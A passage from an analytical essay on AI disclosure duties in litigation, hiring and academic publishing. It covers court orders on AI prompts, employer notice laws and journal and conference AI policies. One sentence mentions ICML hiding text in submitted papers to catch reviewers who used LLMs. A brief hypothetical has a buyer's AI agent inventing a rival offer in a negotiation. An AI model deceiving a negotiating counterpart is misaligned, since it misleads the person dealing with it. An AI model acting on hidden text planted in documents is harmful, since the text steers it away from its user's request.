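On work product, McCormack and Klapper say that Rakoff should have protected a party's own preparation. Langan and colleagues have a better answer here, because trial judges must follow their appeals court, and the Second Circuit had described the protection more narrowly for over twenty years. This helps justify the result for a criminal defendant, but it is a weaker defence of Rakoff's disagreement with *Shih*, where the civil rule applied.

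### The fact, the tool and the chats

An opponent may want to know only whether the other side used AI. Judges have had little reason to decide whether work-product protection covers that fact alone, because the parties in these disputes had usually admitted using AI. *Cendant* suggests that the protection doesn't cover it, and Judge Wang's ruling in *Hessert* is consistent with that view.

The main dispute in *Morgan* was whether Archie Morgan had to name the AI tool he was using. He was suing his former employer, V2X, without a lawyer, and V2X wanted the name so that it could check what might happen to its confidential documents. Morgan replied that his choice of tool was part of his strategy. Braswell ordered him to name any tool he had used with confidential information, because he hadn't explained how the name would reveal his thinking and he appeared to have uploaded such information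 already. She left open the possibility that a tool's name could reveal strategy in another case. A program built to predict one judge's rulings might, for example.

Braswell also concluded that the work-product doctrine can protect a self-represented litigant's prompts and the AI's answers. But as Langan and colleagues note, V2X hadn't asked for them, so she didn't have to rule on an actual request.

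The plaintiffs in a New York business dispute sought a self-represented defendant's AI records from OpenAI instead of from him. They subpoenaed the prompts, uploads and answers that the defendant, John Recchio, had used to prepare his filings, along with every chat that mentioned the plaintiffs or the company at issue. In *Assini v Hayward*, Justice Fischer (2026) followed Braswell and cancelled the subpoena.

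Fischer's decision is brief for such a broad request. New York law requires a party claiming this protection to show that it prepared the material solely for litigation, and some of Recchio's chats about the company may have concerned ordinary business. Fischer didn't separate any such chats from those prepared for litigation. She warned Recchio that his use of AI was frustrating the case and that he could face sanctions for breaking the state's rules on it.

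### When an expert uses AI

An expert witness has less privacy than a litigant. The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, is suing Shell companies over a fuel terminal in Connecticut. Its expert is the Harvard historian Naomi Oreskes, whose research assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4o to filter documents. Oreskes testified that she had used AI "as a sieve" to find the ones that might be relevant.

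In May 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the group to disclose the prompts, treating them as part of the expert's method. District Judge Vernon Oliver upheld the order in November, according to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026). Federal rules require an expert's report to include the basis for the expert's opinions, and Oliver also held that this includes the prompts that determined which documents she read. The group has until 18 December 2026 to comply.

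Shell can't tell from the documents Oreskes cites whether the AI left out others that would have weakened her conclusions, so it needs the prompts. But the group told Shell in 2025 that it hadn't stored the experimental prompts, so even a successful request may produce an incomplete record. An expert who expects to testify should save the prompts from the start.

### Putting the other side's documents into a chatbot

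Many older protective orders, which cover confidential documents exchanged in discovery, don't mention AI. The amendment in *Morgan* is one of the first detailed provisions on the subject, according to Kirkland's *A Federal Court Charts a Path on AI* (2026).

Both sides in *Morgan* accepted that the order should keep confidential documents out of AI training but disagreed about the wording. According to the legal software company Clio, Braswell barred the parties from putting confidential information into an AI platform unless the provider's contract restricts how the provider can use it. In practice this rules out the standard versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Morgan had complained that V2X's proposed restrictions would hold him back while its law firm kept using its own AI system. The final wording treats both sides alike, but a large firm can negotiate a suitable contract more easily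 than a person working alone. The law firm Sidley raises the same concern about access to the courts in *Generative AI in Discovery*.

The order in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals* goes further. It bars the use of "open-loop" AI tools, which may let data leave the user's control, on all discovery material and not just the confidential part, according to *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools* (Smith, 2026). That account appears on the website of Everlaw, which sells secure software of the kind the order favours. A blanket ban is easier to follow because nobody has to sort the documents first, but it keeps litigants from using an ordinary chatbot to read harmless documents.

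These orders are hard to enforce because an opponent can't see whether a document has been uploaded. Patti rejected the request for Warner's records partly because nobody had evidence that she had uploaded confidential documents. The company had questioned her about AI at length under oath, and Patti told it that its "preoccupation" with the subject had to stop. Spencer Fane reports that in the Texas case, Dorfman protected the chats but ordered the company to disclose what discovery material and work product it had shared with ChatGPT. That lets an opponent trace its own documents without reading the chats.

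### What follows for a duty to tell

These rulings don't give an opponent a general right to know about AI use. V2X got the name of a tool because its own documents were at risk, and Shell got the prompts because it had to test an expert's evidence. Warner's employer had no comparable reason, and Patti thought Warner's use of AI had little to do with whether the employer had discriminated against her. A disclosure duty based on these cases would require litigants to tell the opponent when AI had shaped their evidence or received the opponent's confidential documents, but not when they had used a chatbot to improve a brief.

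Litigants would have to volunteer this information, because an opponent who doesn't suspect AI use won't think to ask. A broader duty to disclose could also start more disputes than it settled. Once a litigant discloses using AI, the opponent is likely to ask for the records, and someone without a lawyer may have to spend weeks resisting that request, as Warner did.

Nobody can demand a counterpart's AI chats outside a lawsuit, but a later lawsuit may expose them. If the seller of the cargo bike sued Maria over the rival offer that her agent invented, he could ask for the instructions she had given the agent, which would show whether she had told it to lie. She would have trouble calling them work product, because she wrote them to buy a bike, not to prepare for a lawsuit.

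## What must employers and job applicants tell each other?

A rejected applicant who suspects that software ranked them last can't use discovery to check unless they sue. Several legislatures have responded by requiring employers to disclose their AI tools, but no comparable law seems to require the same of applicants. Applicants mainly have to follow the employer's instructions about AI, and the law rarely matters unless they lie.

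A practical reason to treat employers and applicants differently is that an employer can ask every applicant about AI use and reject anyone who won't answer, while an applicant who asks the employer may get no reply.

### When an employer has to give notice

| Law and starting date | What triggers notice | When the applicant learns | What the applicant can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, July 2023 | a score or ranking that dominates the decision | at least 10 business days before use | ask for another selection process, which the employer can refuse |
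| Illinois, January 2026 | AI use in an employment decision | not settled | file a charge with the state or sue |
| Ontario, January 2026 | AI that screens, assesses or selects applicants | in the job posting | decide whether to apply |
| Colorado, January 2027 | an output that affects the outcome | before use, and within 30 days after a rejection | correct facts and ask for human review |
| California, January 2027 | software that decides without real human involvement | by the time the employer collects the data | ask how the software reached its result; sometimes opt out or appeal |
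| EU AI Act, December 2027 | a recruitment system that makes or helps make the decision | no fixed time | ask for an explanation |

New York City's regulations limit Local Law 144 to tools whose output is the only factor in an employment decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules a person's conclusion. An employer whose recruiters read each CV alongside its score can decide that the law doesn't apply and not tell applicants about the tool. Employers covered by the law must tell applicants and publish a summary of an independent audit that compares the tool's results by sex and by race or ethnicity.

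Illinois has a much broader but much less detailed law. Since 1 January 2026, House Bill 3773 has required employers with even one employee in the state to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions, according to the law firm Burke Warren's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Withdraws Proposed AI in Employment Rules* (2026). In May 2026, the state's human rights department proposed rules on the content and timing of the notice. It withdrew them on 2 June, saying it needed to work with other agencies, and gave no new date. Employers must therefore give notice without official rules on what to say.

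The withdrawn rules would have required an employer to give notice whenever AI "influences or facilitates" a decision, even in a minor way, according to Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026). The notice would have named the product and its developer, the decision it influenced, the data it collected and a person to contact. The rules would also have settled whether applicants get the notice, which the statute leaves unclear. The statute covers AI in recruitment and hiring, but its sentence on notice mentions only an "employee". Seyfarth and Burke Warren both read it as protecting applicants too, which makes sense because a notice about hiring would otherwise reach only people who already work for the employer.

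In Ontario, employers with at least 25 employees must say in a publicly advertised job posting if they use AI to screen, assess or select applicants. One sentence is enough, and applicants see it before they start an application. But employers needn't say whether the AI sorts CVs for a recruiter to read or rejects most of them unread.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, replaces the state's earlier AI law with a narrower one. An employer must give notice if a tool's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking candidates. Employers generally don't have to give notice of a tool that only summarises applications for a person to read. A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower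 Statute* (2026).

California's rules start on the same day but cover fewer employers and fewer tools. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that they apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in yearly revenue, while Colorado's law covers organisations of any size, including non-profits. California also exempts a tool if a person who understands its output reviews that output alongside other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Many employers that keep a recruiter involved will therefore have to give notice in Colorado but not in California.

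The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment software as high-risk, and an employer that uses it to make or help make decisions about applicants will have to tell them. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already requires employers to tell applicants about significant decisions that software makes alone, and it generally gives those applicants a right to human intervention. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning might cover an applicant's score if a recruiter almost always follows it.

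### What an applicant can do with the notice

Suppose a payroll clerk in Denver applies for a job in 2027, and the screening software misreads her twelve years of experience as two. A notice in the job posting that the employer uses AI would not help her, because she still would not know about the error.

Colorado's second notice is more useful because it comes after the rejection. The employer must describe the decision and the tool's part in it, and tell her how to find out the tool's name, its developer and the kinds of personal data it used. She can then correct the twelve years and ask a person to reconsider. That person must be trained and have the authority to overturn the decision, and must look at the original evidence rather than simply defer to the software.

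The law lets the clerk correct only the facts behind a score or prediction, not the score or prediction itself. The employer has to offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Argento, Gordon and Wang (2026), in *Colorado Amends its Artificial Intelligence Law, Substantially Reducing Obligations on Employers*, suggest that an employer may have a reasonable argument for refusing review when a parallel human process would make the software not worth its cost. That argument would be strongest for employers that use software to reject the most people, and their applicants need the review most. Even if someone does review the clerk's application, the employer may have filled the job by then.

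She can't sue under this law if the employer ignores her. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, and usually only after giving the employer 60 days to fix the problem, if it can be fixed. The attorney general's office said with its draft rules in October that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adjust, so an employer that carelessly fails to send an applicant a notice may face no consequences at first. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complains on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise doesn't bind the office and gives businesses nothing definite to plan around.

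It isn't clear whether the clerk would have the same rights if she lived in Utah and applied for the Denver job. Argento and colleagues say the law doesn't protect applicants from outside Colorado. But the law's definition of a consumer also includes anyone being evaluated for an opportunity in Colorado by someone doing business there, which seems to describe her. Freelancers are more clearly excluded, because the law's employment provisions cover only work that may create an employer-employee relationship. Under those provisions, a client that used AI to choose between freelance copywriters would not have to tell them.

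California lets people opt out of an automated decision or appeal to a human, but Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for tools that a business uses solely to assess someone's ability to do a job, provided they work for that purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate. Many hiring tools could qualify. An applicant can still ask how the software used their information and what result it produced.

In Illinois, the notice may matter most because it can help someone bring a discrimination claim. The state's human rights law prohibits AI that discriminates against protected groups, and someone who knows that AI was involved can ask whether it discriminated. SHRM's *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act* explains that people can enforce the law through an official charge or a civil lawsuit. They therefore don't depend on the attorney general, as applicants in Colorado will.

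Without notice, applicants have to guess whether an employer used AI to screen them. Derek Mobley, who is suing the software company Workday for discrimination, says one rejection reached him at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. The timing suggests that no person read his application, but it doesn't show what the software did. In May 2025, a federal judge in California allowed his age discrimination claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40.

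Under an older Illinois law, in effect since 2020, employers that ask for recorded video interviews and use AI to analyse them must first explain how the AI works and get the applicant's consent. Applicants can refuse, but the law doesn't require employers to offer them another kind of interview, so they may lose their chance at the job.

A more detailed notice can also help applicants prepare for the software. Pagan and colleagues found that some models give higher scores to letters written by certain other models, so naming the product in advance, as the withdrawn Illinois rules would have required, could reward applicants who pick the right chatbot. People may also present themselves differently when they know AI will assess them. Colorado largely avoids the first problem by requiring employers to name the tool only after a rejection, and only if the applicant asks.

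### Do employers give these notices?

New York City's disclosure law has the longest record, and it is poor. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found 18 bias audits and 13 notices. The remaining employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used the tools it covers, and others may have concluded that it didn't apply because their recruiters had enough influence over decisions. Applicants can't tell these cases apart, because an employer that decides the law doesn't apply doesn't have to tell anyone.

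The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city agency responsible for the law had received only two complaints about such tools in two years. The agency had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The auditors also called the city's information line with questions about hiring software, and operators misdirected three-quarters of the calls.

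People who never receive a notice don't know that they could complain about its absence, so two complaints are weak evidence that applicants don't mind AI screening. Nobody seems to have counted how many New Yorkers asked for another selection process, or how many employers agreed.

No similar audit of Illinois or Ontario seems to exist, and Colorado's duties haven't started. It is therefore unknown whether a detailed notice after a rejection leads people to correct errors. Colorado could find out by requiring employers to report how many rejected applicants ask for a review and how many decisions change. Its law requires employers to keep records for three years but doesn't require them to publish those records.

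### What applicants have to say

The claims in a cover letter about the applicant's experience and interest in the job have to be true, whoever wrote them. As in a negotiation, applicants can usually stay silent about AI if nobody asks, but they can't falsely deny using it.

Employers rarely need a court to deal with a false denial. They can reject the applicant or withdraw the offer, and most American employers can dismiss someone for any reason that isn't illegal. If the employee later sues for unlawful discrimination, the lie may also limit what the employer owes. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), the US Supreme Court allowed this when an employer discovers misconduct serious enough to justify dismissal, and lower courts have applied the rule to lies on job applications.

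Job applicants who tell serious lies can go to prison. Jon Andrewes invented university degrees to get senior posts in the English health service and received a two-year sentence. The UK Supreme Court (2022) also ordered him to hand over about £97,000 of his earnings. A false answer about using a chatbot to tidy a cover letter is far less serious, because an employer would find it much harder to show that the answer decided who got the job.

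Applicants' obligations therefore depend mostly on the employer's instructions, which have changed quickly. Anthropic, which makes Claude, used to ask applicants not to use AI assistants when applying. In July 2025 it instead published guidance for each stage. Applicants could use Claude to refine an application they had first drafted themselves and to prepare for interviews. They had to complete take-home tests and live interviews without AI unless the company told them otherwise.

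Under guidelines for its recruiters that Business Insider reported in February 2025, Amazon could disqualify candidates who used generative AI during an interview without permission. That June, the design company Canva announced that it expected candidates for engineering jobs to use AI in technical interviews, because its engineers use AI at work.

None of these policies depends on applicants volunteering whether they used AI. Anthropic already invites all applicants to refine their letters with AI, so an applicant who discloses doing so tells the company little. Disclosure is more useful when an employer has given no instructions, or when an applicant has mistakenly gone beyond what the instructions allow.

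Isley and colleagues' admissions study showed that a ban on AI use works less well than it may appear to, even when applicants sign it. A tick-box on a job application form may work no better, and honest applicants lose most when others ignore it.

### Cover letters and live interviews

An employer has little reason to assume that an applicant wrote a cover letter alone, since a friend or a careers adviser may have rewritten half of it. For most jobs, the letter also conveys facts about the applicant, such as which machines a technician has repaired. An applicant does the employer no harm by using a chatbot to arrange those facts clearly, as long as they are true.

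A live interview, by contrast, tests what the candidate can recall, explain and work out during the conversation. If a chatbot supplies the answers on a second screen, the interviewer is unknowingly assessing the chatbot. Preparing with a chatbot the night before is like preparing with a coach, and interviewers don't need to be told about either.

A ban is also easier to justify in an interview because the interviewer can set the conditions and ask follow-up questions. An applicant who merely read out an explanation of a database error may struggle when asked what would happen if the table were twice as large. The employer can't test a letter this way unless it interviews the applicant.

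Some uses of AI in an interview don't replace the candidate's thinking. A deaf candidate may need live captions, and an AI program can produce them without suggesting answers. A rule against all AI would exclude her for using captions to read the questions. A better rule would forbid tools that suggest what to say and permit those that help a person follow the conversation.

The employer may be using AI in the same interview. Argento and colleagues think that Colorado's law probably doesn't cover transcription and note-taking tools, which employers often use in interviews. A candidate could have to turn off her AI while the interviewer's AI records every word, and that law wouldn't require the employer to tell her. If the employer only wants accurate notes, not telling her isn't unfair in the way secret scoring would be, but telling her takes one sentence and lets her object to having her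 voice recorded.

Take-home tests are harder to classify. They measure ability, as an interview does, but the employer can't see who is doing the work. If the job involves writing code with AI every day, the employer would learn more by allowing AI in the test and discussing the result afterwards than by imposing a ban that only some candidates obey.

Companies that sell interview monitoring often publish alarming figures about cheating, but these figures are weak evidence of how common it is. The companies profit from the alarm, their customers may be employers that already suspect a problem, and a candidate who looks away from the camera may just be thinking. An employer should not treat a vendor's percentage as the chance that a particular candidate cheated.

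### What hidden AI writing does to an application

The more serious case for telling employers about AI-written letters is that a good letter used to show that someone had made an effort. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained that an action can reveal ability if it takes time, money or effort, and takes less from able people than from others. Once a chatbot can write a tailored letter in seconds, almost anyone can send one, and the employer learns less from it.

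*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) tested this with records from Freelancer.com, where workers send a short proposal and a price for each job. Galdin says in the Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers receive about 60 applications within a few minutes, so even a little information beyond the price is valuable. The study covered 2.7 million applications and 61,000 coding jobs, which had budgets between $30 and $250 and were posted from January 2021 to July 2024.

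Galdin and Silbert had a language model rate how well each proposal fitted the job by answering nine questions, such as whether the worker had read the details and understood the task. If workers had copied a proposal almost word for word from their earlier ones, Galdin and Silbert gave it no credit for tailoring. They measured effort by the time between a worker first opening the job post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

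Before language models spread, a proposal that was better tailored by one standard deviation raised a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26. Better-tailored proposals also tended to take more effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models spread, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted completion. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort.

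To estimate who loses from this, Galdin and Silbert built a mathematical model of how workers choose their prices and effort and how employers choose among workers. They fitted it to data from before ChatGPT, then simulated the same market with proposals that revealed nothing. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The average winning price fell from about $108 to $103.

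Cheaper workers gained because employers had little besides price to judge them by. Ratings, country and the other visible details explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. More capable workers also tended to need slightly higher pay, so they did worse when price mattered more. Capable workers with high costs lost the most, with employers hiring them 24% less often. Employers as a group were about as well off as before, because they paid less for the weaker workers they hired.

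These percentages come from a simulation in which written proposals lose all their value, not from measurements of what AI has already done. "Ability" in the model is an estimate based on the worker's price and the time spent on the application, not a test of coding skill. Someone might take longer over a proposal because they had few other jobs to apply for. The simulation leaves out any improvement AI makes to the work itself. Most employers filling a permanent job also interview applicants, which should recover some of the information the letter no longer gives.

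*Signaling in the Age of AI* reports that, on the same site, the link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52% in the five months after the AI writing tool arrived in April 2023. Employers relied more on workers' past ratings and reviews instead, which probably makes it harder for newcomers to get a first job. The study found no change in the overall number of hires, wages or completed jobs, but describes this result as preliminary. These totals could stay the same even if better workers were losing jobs to worse ones, so the finding doesn't contradict the simulation's main result.

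Applicants who didn't use the tool were harmed too. Employers couldn't see who had used it, and the link between tailoring a letter and getting a reply weakened by about 36% for letters written without the tool, compared with 70% for letters written with it. Some applicants who didn't use the tool had probably used ChatGPT, but a worker who spent twenty minutes on a letter still had a harder time standing out than before. This is the best argument for disclosure by applicants, because hidden AI use can harm rivals as well as mislead the employer.

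*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) found in an experiment that generative AI can make screening less accurate. *Labor market signals* (2026) found in two field experiments that AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but didn't lead to more interviews. This was because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters care little about. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI put more value on good letters written by people.

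That last result suggests that knowing about AI could restore some of the value of writing one's own letter, though recruiters would need to be able to tell which applicants had done so. An applicant who used AI has little reason to admit it, particularly if the recruiter would then trust them less, and an applicant who didn't use it can't easily prove that.

Asking applicants only whether they used AI would also treat very different letters alike. On Freelancer.com, most workers sent the AI's draft with little or no editing, but those who spent longer revising it were more likely to get the job. An employer that wants to know how much effort an applicant made could ask for something a chatbot can't supply as easily, such as a ten-minute conversation about the job. Galdin and Silbert suggest short trial contracts, which let an employer judge the work directly. A paid trial day costs more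 than reading a letter, but it lets newcomers with no ratings show what they can do.

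## What must authors and reviewers tell each other?

Reviewers usually have only the paper to judge, whereas a recruiter who learns little from a cover letter can still interview the applicant. Authors usually know their reviewers only through the reviews. Both sides now use AI for this writing. Publishers and conferences mostly make authors disclose it in the paper, where reviewers and later readers can see it. But reviewers who have to disclose AI use often tell only the editor or organisers.

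### What authors have to disclose

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* says that people who used a chatbot or an image generator to produce a paper should describe how they used it in both the cover letter and the paper. If they don't, the journal may in some circumstances treat the omission as misconduct. ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* advises editors to ask authors directly whether they used AI, and warns that some may not admit it.

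The publisher Elsevier, which updated its *Generative AI policies for journals* in August 2026, requires authors to add a separate statement to the paper explaining which tool they used, why, and how they checked its output. The statement also appears in the published article. Authors needn't mention spelling and grammar checks, or assistive software used only because of a disability, but they must disclose AI that substantially changed their sentences or reorganised part of the text. If they used AI in the research itself, they describe that in the Methods section.

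Elsevier also advises authors to keep records, such as prompts and earlier drafts, because an editor may ask to see how they used AI. In the court cases of 2026, judges mostly refused to give opponents such records. An editor has a better claim to them because an editor decides the outcome and has no stake in beating the author.

Springer Nature, another large publisher, has changed its rule on AI-assisted copy editing. In an older version of *AI guidance for our researchers and communities*, it told authors that they didn't need to declare such editing. In the newer *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers*, it tells them to declare it at the end of the paper. An author who relies on a saved copy of the old page could break the new rule without knowing.

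The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, requires some AI use to be disclosed and only recommends disclosing the rest. Its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, which covers the 2027 meeting, requires every paper to contain a section on AI use and authors to answer questions on the submission form. They must disclose AI that proposed hypotheses, helped design experiments, assisted with proofs, created synthetic data, interpreted results or translated text. Disclosure is only recommended for help with drafting, editing or finding literature.

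ICLR requires authors to disclose AI that helped "implement methods" but only recommends disclosing AI that wrote or edited code. In machine learning, implementing a method usually means writing code, so some tasks could fall under either the requirement or the recommendation.

NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, had a narrower rule in 2025. If an LLM was an important part of the method, NeurIPS wanted the experimental section to describe how it was used. So an author who had a chatbot rewrite her introduction would have to disclose it in an Elsevier journal, but not under this rule or ICLR's.

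ICLR's order of priorities makes more sense for reviewers. They can judge the clarity of a sentence by reading it, whoever wrote it, but they can't tell from a results table that an AI invented the survey answers behind it, or from a proof that nobody has checked a step a chatbot supplied. For much the same reason, some courts set stricter rules for evidence than for argument.

### Who reads the statement, and when

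| Rules | Author's statement | Reviewer's statement |
|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | in the cover letter, for the editor, and in the paper, for reviewers and later readers | to the journal |
| Elsevier | in the paper, for editors and reviewers at submission and readers after publication | in the review report |
| ICLR 2027 | in the paper and on the submission form | on the review form, with the reviewer's original text, which authors don't see |

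Reviewers see a paper's statement about AI use before they decide, but readers see it only if the paper is published. In *Updated generative AI policies for journals*, Zhang (2026) says Elsevier wants to help readers, reviewers and editors understand where AI played a meaningful role. At the journals of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, editors and reviewers also decide whether the authors' use of AI was appropriate (*Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies*). An author who discloses AI use can therefore be rejected for it before any reader benefits from the disclosure.

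In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) warn that authors who disclose AI translation may reveal that they aren't native English speakers, which could feed reviewers' prejudices. They suggest hiding statements about language help during review. ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers, but its 2027 rules require authors to disclose translation in the paper, so a reviewer may learn that the author wrote the paper in another language.

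A journal could hold back the sentence about translation until it has accepted the paper. Readers would still get it, which is of some use because a translation can distort a technical claim. Reviewers have more reason to know about an AI-written proof straight away, since they are supposed to check it.

### How many authors comply

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) studied 5,114 journals from the most-cited quarter of their fields. In January 2025, about 70% had a policy on authors' use of AI in writing. Of those journals, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI, and two allowed it without disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

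He and Bu then used word patterns to estimate how much AI text appeared in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers published between 2021 and mid-2025. The amount grew at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy. They take this as a sign that the policies haven't slowed the spread of AI. That's true, but we can learn little about disclosure from it, because a rule that lets people use AI openly isn't meant to reduce its use.

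Among 75,172 papers published since 2023, they found 76 that disclosed AI help with writing, about 0.1%. The rate rose over time but was only 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. About two-thirds of the 76 came from journals with an AI policy, but about 70% of all the journals had one, so there is little sign that the policies led to even these few disclosures.

The true rate is probably higher. He and Bu describe finding the statements in the methods and acknowledgements sections, so they may have missed some in separate declarations like Elsevier's. They also didn't know when each journal adopted its policy, and some authors may have finished their papers before there was a rule to follow. Their estimate that AI use exceeded disclosure by 40 to 1 is also rough, because they divided a proportion of text by a proportion of papers.

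Medical journals that count disclosures at submission find more of them, though still not many. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5.7% of 25,114 manuscripts sent to 49 BMJ Group journals disclosed AI use. Earlier studies had put actual use between 28% and 76%. The American Medical Association's JAMA Network journals have required authors to answer a question about AI since 2023, according to *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues). *Author AI Disclosure* reports that the share who said yes rose to at most 6%.

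Computer scientists disclose far more often. Mohapatra and Pruthi examined 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and found a statement about AI use in 64%. At EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing, 40% of accepted papers had one.

Part of the gap arises because the ICLR papers are newer than He and Bu's, and because Mohapatra and Pruthi searched whole papers for any kind of AI use. The form of the request may also matter. In 2026, ICLR required authors to disclose LLM use and encouraged them to give it its own section, so an author without one could see that something was missing. At EMNLP, authors could make the statement in the paper or on a checklist.

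But the JAMA Network asks every author, and very few admit using AI, so asking directly can't explain everything. Norms in the two fields probably matter more. A machine-learning researcher who admits to polishing a paper with an LLM is doing what colleagues do every day. A doctor may worry that a reviewer will think less of the work, or may not regard polishing as "use" at all. STM, an association of academic publishers, says in its *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025) that authors are unsure what to declare because guidelines haven't kept up with the tools.

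The high disclosure rate at ICLR also looks better than it is. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary disclosure is for 21 research tasks, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Generating synthetic data averaged 4.02 and proposing hypotheses 3.54, while editing for readability was near the bottom. Yet 96.5% of the ICLR statements mentioned editing and only 2.1% mentioned synthetic data. Authors may edit with AI far more often than they generate data with it, and they may also disclose the uses that embarrass them least.

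Ninety-five of the ICLR submissions contained an identical three-paragraph statement. It said that an LLM had polished the language and played no part in the ideas or the analysis. The papers had no authors in common, though Mohapatra and Pruthi first suspected they did. Pangram, an AI-text detector, classed the statement itself as AI-generated. The statement may have been accurate in all 95 cases, but reviewers had no reason to trust it.

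Mohapatra and Pruthi proposed listing the tasks that matter and giving authors a template statement to fill in, and ICLR's 2027 policy closely follows this remedy. In the template, authors name the important tasks they did without AI as well as those they did with it, which makes an omission harder to excuse as an oversight. The template could also produce thousands of nearly identical statements, although ICLR invites authors to add to it.

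### What reviewers may do with a paper

Reviewers receive unpublished work in confidence. Suppose a chemist submits a paper on a catalyst she hopes to patent, and a reviewer pastes it into a free chatbot whose provider trains on what users enter. Telling her afterwards wouldn't make the paper confidential again, so the rules for reviewers start with permission.

ICMJE treats a submitted manuscript as the authors' privileged communication. It says editors and reviewers shouldn't upload it to an AI system that can't guarantee confidentiality unless the authors explicitly agree. Elsevier tells reviewers not to upload any part of a manuscript to an AI tool, but it lets them use a private one, which doesn't keep or learn from what they enter, to improve the wording of their report or look for background literature.

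Reviewers who use AI should also disclose it to the journal, according to ICMJE's *Use of AI by Reviewers*. Elsevier asks reviewers to state in the review report which tool they used and why, so authors may see the disclosure too if the editor forwards the report unchanged. Computer science conferences vary more. Kim and colleagues compared their rules for 2025 and 2026 and found that some, such as the computer vision conference CVPR, banned LLMs from reviewing. Conferences run by the Association for Computing Machinery allowed help with wording and didn't require reviewers to disclose it. ICLR required disclosure of any use, even cosmetic.

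For 2027, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires a reviewer who has an LLM write or edit any part of a review to also submit their original assessment, written without AI, and everything they entered into the model. Authors never see the original, but senior area chairs and programme chairs may compare it with the final review and ask where any added criticism came from.

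There is a fair argument for disclosing a reviewer's AI use only to the chairs. Rejected authors have a motive to blame the AI, and if authors knew which reviews had AI help, many would use their reply to attack the reviewer's method instead of answering the criticism. The chairs have no stake in the result and can disregard a bad review. Authors can already point out errors, such as criticism of an experiment that isn't in the paper, and these count against the review whether a person or a model made them.

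This only works if reviewers tell the chairs. The JAMA Network asks both authors and reviewers about AI, and even fewer reviewers than authors have disclosed using it.

### A choice between two policies

*Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes two small surveys of past reviewers that ICML ran before its 2026 conference. In the second, which had 74 replies, about 40% strongly preferred to review under a ban on LLMs and about 30% strongly preferred to be allowed them. Roughly half said that, as authors, they would insist on a ban. About 40% of respondents also said they would struggle, or might stop reviewing, without AI help in writing. Any single policy would have alienated a large group, so the organisers adopted two policies.

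Fewer authors insisted on the ban when they had to make the choice for real. Kim and colleagues report that authors required it for 7,041 of the 23,918 papers in the main track, or 29.4%. Of the reviewers the organisers asked, 16.2% preferred the ban, 33.9% preferred to be allowed AI, and the rest didn't mind.

The arrangement gives authors a say without telling them anything about a particular reviewer. Under ICML's rules, reviewers and the area chairs who oversee them also could not see which policy a paper's authors had chosen, so they could not hold the choice against the authors.

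The authors got only a promise, and 22.5% of the surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted breaking it. From a sample of reviews, Kim and colleagues estimated that Pangram would class 52.2% of reviews under the ban as fully human-written, compared with 37.0% of other reviews. Even allowing for Pangram's mistakes, an author who required the ban could not count on AI-free reviews.

Under the permissive policy, 36.5% admitted a forbidden use, most commonly asking the model for feedback, questions or unusual cases to raise. About 16% had it draft an outline or part of the review, and 15% had it identify the paper's strengths or weaknesses. Many reviewers also used an LLM in ways the policy didn't mention. The most important was checking whether the paper was technically correct, which 40.7% did. The organisers acknowledged from the start that they couldn't realistically enforce every part of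 the policy. They used hidden text in the papers to catch people who broke the ban, but caught only a small share of them.

### Did the policy affect decisions?

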